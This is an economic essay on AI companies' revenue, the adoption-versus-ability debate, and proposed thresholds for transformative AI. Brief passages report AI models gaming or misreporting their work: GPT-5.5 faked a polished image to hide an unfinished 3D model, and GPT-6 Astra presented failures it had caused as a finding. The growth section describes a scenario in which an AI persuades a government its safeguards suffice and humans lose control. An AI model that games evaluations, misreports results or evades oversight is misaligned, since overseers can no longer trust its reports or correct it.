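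The model also changes what share prices imply about future revenue, because the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises in it from 6% to over 20% a year. If buyers of Anthropic's shares wanted a return of 20% a year instead of 10%, the $83 price would imply revenue of $1.9 trillion in ten years, not $780 billion. That would take average growth of 39% a year, still far slower than Anthropic's growth in its weakest quarter of 2026.

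## Whether slow adoption or missing ability explains the gap

The best AI models do very well on tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic together earn only about one three-hundredth of what Anthropic thinks knowledge work is worth. The reason may be slow adoption, if the models can already do much more and firms need time to put them to use, or missing ability, if the models still can't do most of the work. Dwarkesh thinks the cause is missing ability, because firms would take on a human-level AI as readily as they hire people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very good AI to take decades to spread.

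The explanation for the gap affects what would happen to revenue if the models stopped improving. Revenue could keep growing for years if slow adoption is the limit, but it would soon level off if missing ability is.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If adoption is the limit | If ability is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue between major releases | Keeps rising | Levels off |
| Revenue after a much better model comes out | Changes little at first | Jumps |
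| Number of firms and people using AI | Grows steadily | Grows mainly when models improve |
| Tests on real paid work | AI succeeds at work that employers still give to people | AI fails at most of that work |

Actual revenue may not fit either column neatly because, as You and Bye suggest, each new level of ability may start its own adoption curve. Revenue would then jump after an important release and keep rising for months as more customers found uses for the model.

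Revenue can also jump without a sudden gain in ability. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow group of tasks. Most progress was a "rising tide", a gradual improvement across many tasks at once.

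If one bad step can ruin a job, as Dwarkesh argues, an employer may buy no AI until it reaches a certain level of ability, and then buy a lot. If that level differs between occupations, AI will reach the levels one after another, so total revenue could rise quite smoothly even if ability were the only limit. A smooth revenue curve is therefore weaker evidence for slow adoption than a jump after a particular release is for missing ability.

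### Revenue and customer spending in 2026

You and Bye think revenue may have surged because coding agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The ability explanation predicts a jump like this one, which was large, came soon after a release, and was mostly in the kind of work the model was good at.

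But the fastest growth came in the second quarter, at least four months after the release. Firms may have needed that time to try the agents and give them to more staff. Another improved model, Opus 4.6, came out in February, so some of the later growth may have been a response to that. Anthropic releases models so often that it is hard to observe whether revenue grows without new ones.

OpenAI's autumn figures don't fit either explanation well. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and did far better than earlier models on many tests, yet OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Revenue didn't jump after the release, as it might have if missing ability were the obstacle, or keep rising steadily, as slow adoption would suggest. Competition from Anthropic may explain this, and the figures come from unnamed people, so the episode is weak evidence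 about the market as a whole.

Part of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had, since its net revenue retention is about 900%. This measure compares what the same group of customers spends from one year to the next, counting those who left as spending nothing and excluding new customers. Suppose ten firms each spent $1,000 last year. This year two have left, seven spend $5,000 each and one spends $55,000. The group's spending has risen from $10,000 to $90,000, so net revenue retention is 900%.

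Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure applies to all its customers over the same period, those who were already buying a year ago account for about 73% of its revenue (9 ÷ 12.3), and new customers account for the other 27%.

Most of the growth therefore came from existing customers, which counts against the simplest version of the adoption explanation but not every version. A firm that gave Claude to 50 programmers last year and 450 this year would also spend nine times as much, even if Claude had not improved. Some large customers are software companies that build Anthropic's models into their own products, and their spending rises when they gain users. Retention figures alone can't distinguish these cases from one in which the same people started giving a better model much more work.

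### How many firms and people use AI

In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose only from about 18% to 22% in eight months, a 1.2-fold increase. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in about the same length of time, from the start of 2026 to August. If the number of paying customers grew at the same pace as the number of American firms using AI, average spending per customer must have risen nearly threefold.

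The comparison is rough, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell worldwide, to individuals as well as firms, and the survey gives a small restaurant as much weight as a bank with 200,000 employees. But like the retention figure, the comparison suggests that revenue is rising mainly because existing users spend more.

Adoption also has plenty of room to grow, since nearly four-fifths of American firms don't report using AI in the survey. Many of them may have little use for it, and others may be slow to try it. The survey doesn't show which is more common.

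Individuals have taken up AI faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. The number of users can't double from there, so any tenfold rise in revenue will have to come mostly from people who pay more or do more with AI.

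Programmers are further along in adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which over 70% of developers say they use AI every day, so persuading programmers to try it can no longer be the slow part of adoption.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) suggests that large firms are using AI more without getting much more from it. The share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. This could mean that firms haven't yet reorganised their work around agents, or that the agents aren't good enough. The survey question also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain from AI grew from $1 million to $100 million would be counted the same way both times.

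### Giving AI whole projects

A direct way to measure ability is to give AI work that somebody has already paid for, so that customers' habits, budgets and rules can't affect the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. On average they took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, and the median cost was $200.

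In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents received the client's brief and files for each freelance project. Human judges compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 45.6% of the failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early, though a project could fail in more than one way.

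By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The rise is partly due to a better test set-up, which now gave agents professional design software, up to 24 hours per project, and an AI critic that sent poor work back for revision. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

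Even a score of 15.8% may be worth very little to a client. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first, spends the full $150, and hires a freelancer for $633 whenever the AI fails:

average cost = $150 + 84.2% × $633 = $683

The client would do better to hire the freelancer straight away. With Opus 4.8, which costs at most $50 per project, the average cost is $630, almost exactly what the freelancer charges. Agents don't always use their whole budget, so these figures overstate the AI's cost, but they leave out the time the client spends checking the work. On these numbers, clients who don't use AI for such projects are being sensible, and low revenue isn't evidence of slow adoption.

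AI would be worth much more if clients knew in advance which projects it could do. If they did, and AI could do 15.8% of all knowledge work at a tenth of the human price, it would earn 1.6% of the value of knowledge work, about five times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. The 300-fold gap would then split roughly into a factor of six for missing ability, ten for the lower price, and five for slow adoption. This estimate favors the adoption explanation, because clients usually can't tell beforehand which projects AI can do.

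These projects aren't a fair sample of knowledge work. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which AI does well, and work that involves dealing with clients. Models newer than Fable 5 might also score higher. But the index is also biased in AI's favor. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is and whom to ask about it, so an AI could score high and still be unable to replace them.

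The index also helps explain why AI looks better on other tests. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human judges and tuned it on older models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. Many AI tests rely on automatic marking and may miss such faults.

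In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. None of the results was good enough to use without corrections. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

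Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adoption followed quickly once the model could do the task reliably, which fits the ability explanation well, though this is a small example from an organisation that follows AI closely.

### From more code to more software

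AI has clearly become useful in programming, but its effects on finished products are much smaller, and the reason is unclear. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

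The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3x |

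Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. The gains in commits grew with each generation of tools, from 40% with autocomplete alone to 180% with all three generations, and followed major model launches. The size and timing of these gains support the explanation that missing ability, rather than slow adoption, limited the coding itself.

People still have to review the code, decide what to release and find users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. Jones and Tonetti assume a similar value, 0.3, for the whole economy.

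Their formula implies, roughly, that if writing code makes up half the cost of a release, unlimited free code would multiply the number of releases by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. If AI also took over most of the later stages, eliminating 90% of the total cost, the number would be multiplied by about 2.2. A model that writes code even faster would therefore add little unless it could also do more of the review and planning.

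Demand for software may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users haven't found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that firms write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

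He and colleagues followed one company more closely, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use, so cost wasn't an obstacle.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to adjust for company-wide trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, kept rising with use, and had doubled after roughly nine months. The company came close to its target only in the tenth month.

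This is the best evidence here for slow adoption. Developers had free access and a boss who wanted results, yet most of the gain took months to appear. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

However, the models improved during those months. The company's records don't show which model each developer used, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of different models. When they controlled strictly for the calendar month, the gain was 1.5-fold at the developers' actual level of use. This control removes the effect of any improvement that helped everyone equally, but heavy users may have gained more from the better models. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5.

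Because of the extra code, reviewers each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and they increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. Faults that needed fixing later did not become more common, so the company seems to have eased its review bottleneck without much harm so far. Other firms could do the same, but only if they trusted AI to check work done by AI.

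The company's developers submitted more work, but that doesn't prove the company produced twice as much value. Anthropic's own figures show that code output and value can diverge widely. Mint reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, and much of that increase came from higher demand for its models.

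### Why productivity statistics can't settle it yet

National productivity figures should eventually show it if AI is already raising output a great deal, but the effects that Demirer and colleagues measured are too small to stand out there. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If every developer released 30% more software and each release were worth as much as before, GDP would rise by 0.6%. Over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, much less than the usual year-to-year variation in productivity growth.

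Both explanations predict a small effect on productivity. The economist Robert Solow observed something similar in 1987, when firms were investing rapidly in computers but productivity growth was slow. As He and colleagues note, computers raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked and taught their staff new skills. That precedent favours slow adoption as the explanation, though computers and software were also improving throughout.

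Some of AI's benefits may never appear in economic statistics. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI by early 2026. That is about 0.6% of GDP and several times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning worldwide. If the estimate is right, people already use AI for a good deal of valuable work while paying little or nothing for it, so revenue understates both what AI can do and how widely people have adopted it.

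### Different limits in different kinds of work

The balance between the two explanations varies even within one company. He and colleagues found that AI raised output mainly in code collections created since 2022 and hardly at all in older ones. Slow adoption probably doesn't explain this difference, because the company had the same tools and targets throughout. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would make it harder for an AI to change safely.

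In new programming projects, the models are good enough and most developers use them, so the main limits are now code review, demand and the time people need to learn to work with agents. In design, video and architecture, AI still fails at most complete projects, so faster adoption would mostly produce work that clients reject. In medicine and law, rules and liability might keep people in charge of work that AI could do.

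How long a job takes a person isn't a reliable guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate on freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. The models took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Employers therefore can't assume that AI will take over short jobs first, and may have to test each kind of work separately. That testing takes time, so uneven ability itself slows adoption.

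Adoption could still add a lot of revenue even if the models stopped improving. You and Bye expect $300 billion of combined revenue to be enough for the industry to eventually reach $1 trillion without further progress, which implies that adoption alone might roughly triple revenue. Tripling today's $131 billion would bring the two companies to about 1% of the value of knowledge work. Closing most of the remaining gap would depend on better models and the prices the companies charge.

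## Which economic thresholds would be convincing evidence

People have proposed many economic thresholds as signs that AGI or transformative AI has arrived, from $100 billion of profit to world economic growth of 30% a year. A good threshold should be hard for an ordinary technology to reach but likely to be reached if transformative AI exists, so that both reaching it and falling short are informative. People should also be able to observe it early enough to act. None of the proposals does well on all three criteria.

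### The $100 billion profit clause

The best-known threshold comes from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the two companies could easily dispute in court whether a system met that definition.

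Their 2023 agreement was more concrete. Willison quotes a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. That sum was a total over many years, and the systems only had to be able to earn it, so the common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion of profit" is misleading.

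The $100 billion figure was the sum of the limits on what OpenAI's investors could earn, and didn't come from a theory of what AGI would do to the economy. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains that OpenAI set these limits and that any profit above them went to its non-profit parent.

An ordinary business can earn $100 billion in profit. Walmart would take four and a half years at its latest annual profit, and Alphabet now earns more than that each year. A company with transformative AI might earn much less, if competition kept its prices low or it spent everything on computing. When the clause became public, The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in its best quarter, and a company earning at that rate would need almost 26 years to accumulate $100 billion.

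The word "ability" meant that OpenAI could have met the threshold before earning the money, which could have given earlier warning. But someone would have had to judge a forecast of future profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft both had a financial interest in the answer. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The panel's approval would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and, if it came before the end of 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 in any case.

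The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and the Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. The article quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who said the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel no longer exists, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

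OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud platform, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, so the end of the clause is not evidence that AGI is near or far. But it does suggest that a good threshold is hard to write. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a profit figure, then a panel of experts, and finally settled for calendar dates.

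OpenAI is also still far from making large profits. Ámbito reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter. If OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, as press reports claim, only about $2 billion of the $10 billion was revenue share. Most of the rest was presumably for computing.

### One company's revenue

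An AI company, most likely Anthropic, will probably pass $100 billion in revenue soon. This will be very weak evidence that transformative AI is near, because people who think it is decades away also expect a company to reach that figure. It would be more surprising if none did.

No company has ever had annual revenue of $1 trillion, but one might reach it with an ordinary technology, since the leading smartphone and internet companies together earn about that much. AI companies could also easily miss the threshold for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. If three companies shared the market equally, none would reach $1 trillion until their combined revenue was $3 trillion. The combined revenue of all model companies, excluding their sales to each other, would therefore be a better measure.

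Revenue of $10 trillion would be about 8% of present world output. One participant in the discussion of Larsen's argument thought AI could earn this without being general. It might be better than nearly all humans at engineering, medicine and law, but poor at comedy, manual work or AI research. The participant imagined a single AI company with no competitors, an assumption that matters a lot.

The table shows how much of today's knowledge work AI would have to do to earn each sum, using Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion for the value of that work.

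| Price of AI work compared with the human wage | Share of knowledge work needed for $1 trillion | Share needed for $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.5% | 25% |
| Half | 5% | 50% |
| A third | 7.5% | 75% |
| A tenth | 25% | 250% |

The same revenue is much stronger evidence of transformative AI when AI is cheap, because AI has to do more work to earn it. A monopolist charging human wages for AI labor could earn $10 trillion from a quarter of knowledge work, which might be only a few professions. At a third of the human wage, AI would have to do three-quarters of all knowledge work. At a tenth, doing all of it would bring in only $4 trillion, so the other $6 trillion would have to come from manual work or from work that nobody buys at today's prices.

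### Why speed matters as much as the level

Larsen's defenders think that $10 trillion by 2029 would require AI that could replace most professionals, but that weaker AI might earn the same amount after another decade of adoption. The date matters because much of adoption can't be rushed. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans, for example, has to test the system, agree who is liable for mistakes, connect it to patient records and train the staff, which might take two years. If hospital spending on AI rose tenfold in six months, the most likely explanation would be that the AI needed little of this preparation, much as an experienced doctor needs little when starting at a new hospital.

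Figures from You and Bye imply that adoption alone would raise revenue from today's models much less, to about $400 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. On either estimate, revenue of $10 trillion by 2029 would mean the models had become far better.

The table gives the yearly growth Anthropic would need to reach each level, starting from its $81 billion run rate at the end of October 2026.

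| Deadline | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 3.2x a year | 9.2x a year |
| End of 2030 | 1.8x a year | 3.2x a year |
| End of 2036 | 1.3x a year | 1.6x a year |

Reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2036 would take growth of about 28% a year. A few large American companies have grown that fast, but from a much smaller size. Anthropic projects far less than $1 trillion for 2028, so reaching $1 trillion that year would surprise the company as well as the sceptics.

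Revenue can also rise quickly for reasons other than transformative AI, as Moderna's did in the pandemic. Customers might overspend on AI because they fear falling behind, or because suppliers lend them the money. A threshold should use booked revenue, adjusted for inflation, and the company should have to stay above it for a full year. This delays the warning, but run rates, which project a year's revenue from a shorter period, are too easy to misread.

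### AI coding revenue and programmers' pay

Another threshold, which Kokotajlo has mentioned, is AI coding revenue overtaking the combined income of all software engineers.

The world's programmers probably earn around $1 trillion a year in total. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers who earn about $145,000 each on average, or $250 billion. If another 25 million professional programmers elsewhere average $30,000, they earn $750 billion. The estimate for other countries is a guess. The world total would be $750 billion if average pay outside the United States were $20,000, and about $1.4 trillion if it were $45,000.

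Claude Code alone had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in February 2026, before most of that year's growth. If half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $131 billion in revenue now comes from coding, that half would be $65 billion and would have to grow about 15-fold to reach $1 trillion. That would take two and a half years if coding revenue tripled annually, or nearly four if it doubled.

Passing this threshold would be impressive, but it wouldn't prove that AI had replaced programmers. Airlines spend far more on aircraft and fuel than on pilots, but still need pilots. Employers might likewise spend more on coding agents than on the people who direct them, if the resulting software was worth enough.

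AI could also replace every programmer without reaching the $1 trillion threshold. At a tenth of the human price, doing all of today's programming would bring in only $100 billion a year. A forecaster who relied on the threshold would miss this change, unless cheaper software led people to order ten times as much.

Programmers' total pay may also change, which would move the threshold. If half of them lost their jobs, their total pay would fall to $500 billion and AI coding revenue would pass it more easily. It is better to compare coding revenue with programmers' total pay in 2025 and track their current total pay separately. If coding revenue and current total pay both rise, AI is probably helping programmers do more, but if revenue rises while pay falls, AI is probably taking over their work.

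### Breadth across occupations and replaced labour

An AI company could earn $1 trillion mostly from programmers, whose work suits AI unusually well, and still have little to offer nurses or architects. If the same revenue came in roughly equal shares from 20 unrelated occupations, the peculiarities of any one kind of work could not easily explain it.

Companies could sell narrow AI across many occupations by building a separate product for each, but this would take years. Broad sales are therefore most convincing as evidence when they come quickly and the product needs little tailoring. If a company releases a new model and, with little tailoring, its sales in accounting, engineering and legal work multiply within a year, the model itself must have improved at something these jobs have in common.

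The breadth of revenue growth across occupations is also evidence about Erdil and Besiroglu's view that AI lacks a few major abilities. If AI needs the same missing ability for most jobs, such as staying coherent over long projects, revenue should rise in many occupations at about the same time once AI gains it. Revenue should rise in one occupation after another if the missing ability differs from job to job.

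Revenue from AI that replaces workers is stronger evidence than revenue from AI tools, because the employer has judged that the AI can do the job without them. SemiAnalysis spends heavily on Claude Code, but it still employs people. If an employer dismisses a whole team and gets the same work from an AI, the AI has passed a much harder test.

National employment figures are weak evidence of what individual employers did. Firms also dismiss programmers for reasons other than AI, such as rising interest rates or moving work abroad, and some may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. A more reliable sign would be that total pay fell in the occupations where spending on AI rose most, while those occupations produced as much work as before or more.

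The replacement of human labour isn't convincing evidence of transformative AI unless it happens quickly. Tractors replaced most farm workers, but this took several generations and the workers found other jobs. Karnofsky's wage condition partly addresses this problem by using jobs as they were in 2016, so the standard doesn't change when people move to new ones. But under a similar standard based on medieval jobs, a machine that could do all of them would have counted as transformative even if it could do nothing else.

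It would help to know whether AI also takes over the new jobs that displaced workers move into. Suppose translators lose their work to AI and become checkers of AI translations. If employers still need the checkers ten years later, AI has behaved like earlier labor-saving machines such as the tractor. If AI takes over the checking within a year or two, and then whatever work the checkers move to next, it is close to being able to do any cognitive work.

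### World growth of 10% or 30%

In early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel that companies' own claims to have reached AGI were meaningless, and proposed economic growth as the test instead. Futurism quotes him as saying, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent." Developed countries grow at about 2% a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*.

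Nadella called 10% annual growth "Industrial Revolution type of growth", but the world economy grew only about 1% a year after 1850. His 10% is still well below Cotra's threshold of 20–30%.

An ordinary technology is very unlikely to make the whole world economy grow by 10% in a year, but a single country can grow that fast without transformative AI. China grew at about that rate for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper. Nadella's threshold would be much weaker evidence if growth in one country were enough to meet it.

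Very capable AI could exist for a long time before world economic growth reached 10%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected much slower growth even after rapid AI progress. If growth reached 10% within a few years, most of them would have to change their minds about what AI can do for the economy.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* used a higher threshold, defining explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years.

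Davidson explains how this could happen with a feedback loop in which more output pays for more research, which raises output further. Today the loop is weak because research needs people, and a richer society doesn't have more children. If AI could do the research and the other work, society could use its extra output to build more AI workers, and growth could keep accelerating until something else ran short. No ordinary technology has let society turn extra output into more workers in this way, so growth of 30% would leave little doubt that AI was transformative. But Jones's weak links might prevent such growth even if AI were extremely capable.

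Both growth thresholds, 10% and 30%, would come later than a revenue threshold of $1 trillion. Suppose every dollar of AI revenue comes with four dollars of extra output, including that dollar. To raise world growth from 3% to 10%, AI has to add $8.3 trillion to output in one year, so AI revenue has to rise by about $2.1 trillion that year. Revenue then passes $1 trillion about one year before the end of that year if it is tripling annually, or two years before if it is doubling. For growth of 30%, the lead time is a little over two years with tripling and four years with doubling.

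Christiano's doubling test takes longer still, because it can't be settled until a four-year period is over, although growth of around 19% a year would indicate the likely result much sooner. The test also measures how suddenly AI changes the economy, so it can give the same result in a safe world and a dangerous one. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an expensive human-level AI persuades the government that its safeguards are adequate, and people lose control. Output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, because the AI costs too much to transform the economy at first.

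One proposed growth threshold has already failed as a test for transformative AI. People told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give almost the same chance to world economic growth of 8% by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so anyone who had accepted that reasoning would have concluded that transformative AI by 2032 was very unlikely, even though OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.6-fold that year.

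### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster.

Whether that can happen depends on how easily people and firms can substitute computing for other things. Suppose the price of computing falls by half. If people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. Nordhaus's model can reach a singularity in this case. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, they spend 25% less, and computing's rapid improvement matters less and less to the economy as a whole, which is Jones's weak-links case.

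His tests look for trends that should appear as a singularity approaches:

- Spending shifts towards information goods and services.
- Computers and software make up more of the capital stock.
- The owners of capital receive more of total income, and workers less.
- Productivity grows faster.

Most of his results were negative. Productivity growth had not sped up, for example. Some of the shares were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that he thought a singularity was probably a century or more away.

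His data come from before the AI boom, and a rough update is more mixed. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has risen from about 0.002% of world output at the start of 2024 to 0.11%, so spending has moved quickly towards at least one kind of information service. Investment may have changed most. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or about $30 trillion a year. If AI infrastructure takes $2 trillion in 2027, as Dylan Patel expects, that would be nearly 7% of the total. But investment reflects what companies expect from AI more than what it has done, and American growth is still about 2%.

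AI company accounts could provide a version of the substitution test. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 even though the company cut prices. Nordhaus's singularity case predicts this, but the models also improved and more customers found out about them, which could also explain the rise. The evidence would be clearer if spending on an unchanged model kept rising as its price fell, for long enough that new customers couldn't explain the increase.

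Nordhaus's tests give earlier warning than growth thresholds of 10% or 30%, because shares of spending and income can move before total growth does. They also address the disagreement between Jones and people who expect explosive growth. But an ordinary technology can move the same trends. Smartphones increased spending on information goods, and many economists think robots and imports have lowered workers' share of income.

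### How strong each threshold would be

The table compares the thresholds as evidence for the claim that, by the end of 2030, someone will have built AI that meets Cotra's definition, whether or not firms have put it to use. The probabilities are the author's judgement and only illustrate the reasoning.

In the row marked "broad", no occupation accounts for more than a fifth of the company's revenue, and total pay has fallen by at least a tenth since 2025 in five or more of the occupations where employers use AI most.

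| Threshold | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if reached | Likelihood ratio if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company's total profits pass $100 billion by end of 2030 | 70% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| One company's revenue passes $100 billion by mid-2027 | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| One company's revenue passes $1 trillion by end of 2030 | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
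| One company's revenue passes $1 trillion by end of 2028 | 28% | 4% | 7 | 0.75 |
| The same, and broad | 16% | 0.8% | 20 | 0.85 |
| One company's revenue passes $10 trillion by end of 2030 | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 0.9 |
| AI coding revenue passes programmers' 2025 pay by end of 2030 | 30% | 6% | 5 | 0.74 |
| Most of Nordhaus's tests are positive by end of 2030 | 15% | 3% | 5 | 0.88 |
| World output grows 10% in a year by end of 2030 | 6% | 0.2% | 30 | 0.94 |
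| World output grows 30% in a year by end of 2030 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |
| World output doubles in four years by end of 2030 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 1.0 |

The events with the highest likelihood ratios will probably not happen by 2030 even if the claim is true. World economic growth of 30% would be conclusive, but even with transformative AI it would have only a 1% chance of happening by then, so its absence would be almost no evidence against the claim. Revenue of $1 trillion by the end of 2028 would be less conclusive but is far more likely to be useful.

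Reaching $1 trillion by the earlier deadline is stronger evidence than reaching it by the later one, with a likelihood ratio of 7 instead of 3. Adding requirements for breadth across occupations and replaced labour raises the ratio to 20. These requirements make the event only somewhat less likely if the claim is true, but a fifth as likely if it is false, because an ordinary technology would probably earn the money in fewer occupations and leave most people's pay unchanged.

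Suppose someone now gives the claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a company passes $1 trillion by the end of 2028 and the revenue is broad:

new odds = 1/9 × 20 = 2.2, which is a probability of 69%

If we knew nothing about breadth, the ratio of 7 would bring the probability to 44%. A sceptic who started at 1% would reach 17% after seeing the broad version, and might reasonably want more evidence.

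The result depends most on the smallest number in the calculation, the chance that an ordinary technology would meet the broad threshold. If that chance were 4% instead of 0.8%, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would rise only to 31%. Nobody can estimate such a small chance well, because no ordinary technology has come close to the threshold so quickly.

Multiplying the ratios together would count some evidence twice, because many of the events overlap. For example, a company that passes $1 trillion by the end of 2028 has almost certainly passed it by the end of 2030.

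### What would count against transformative AI being near

Missing most of the thresholds in the table would be only weak evidence against transformative AI by 2030. Missing one lowers the odds by half at most, except for the $100 billion revenue threshold, which Anthropic has nearly reached. Stronger evidence against it would come from events that would be unlikely if transformative AI were close.

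One such event would be combined AI revenue growing by less than 50% in both 2027 and 2028 while benchmark scores kept rising. At 50% a year, today's $131 billion would grow to about $295 billion after two years, and reaching $10 trillion would take almost nine more years at the same pace.

Benchmark scores would help explain a slowdown in revenue. If scores and revenue both stalled, AI research might just be going through a bad period. If scores kept rising while revenue slowed, the models would be getting better at tests without getting much better at work customers would pay for. This would support Dwarkesh's view that the models lack something the tests don't measure.

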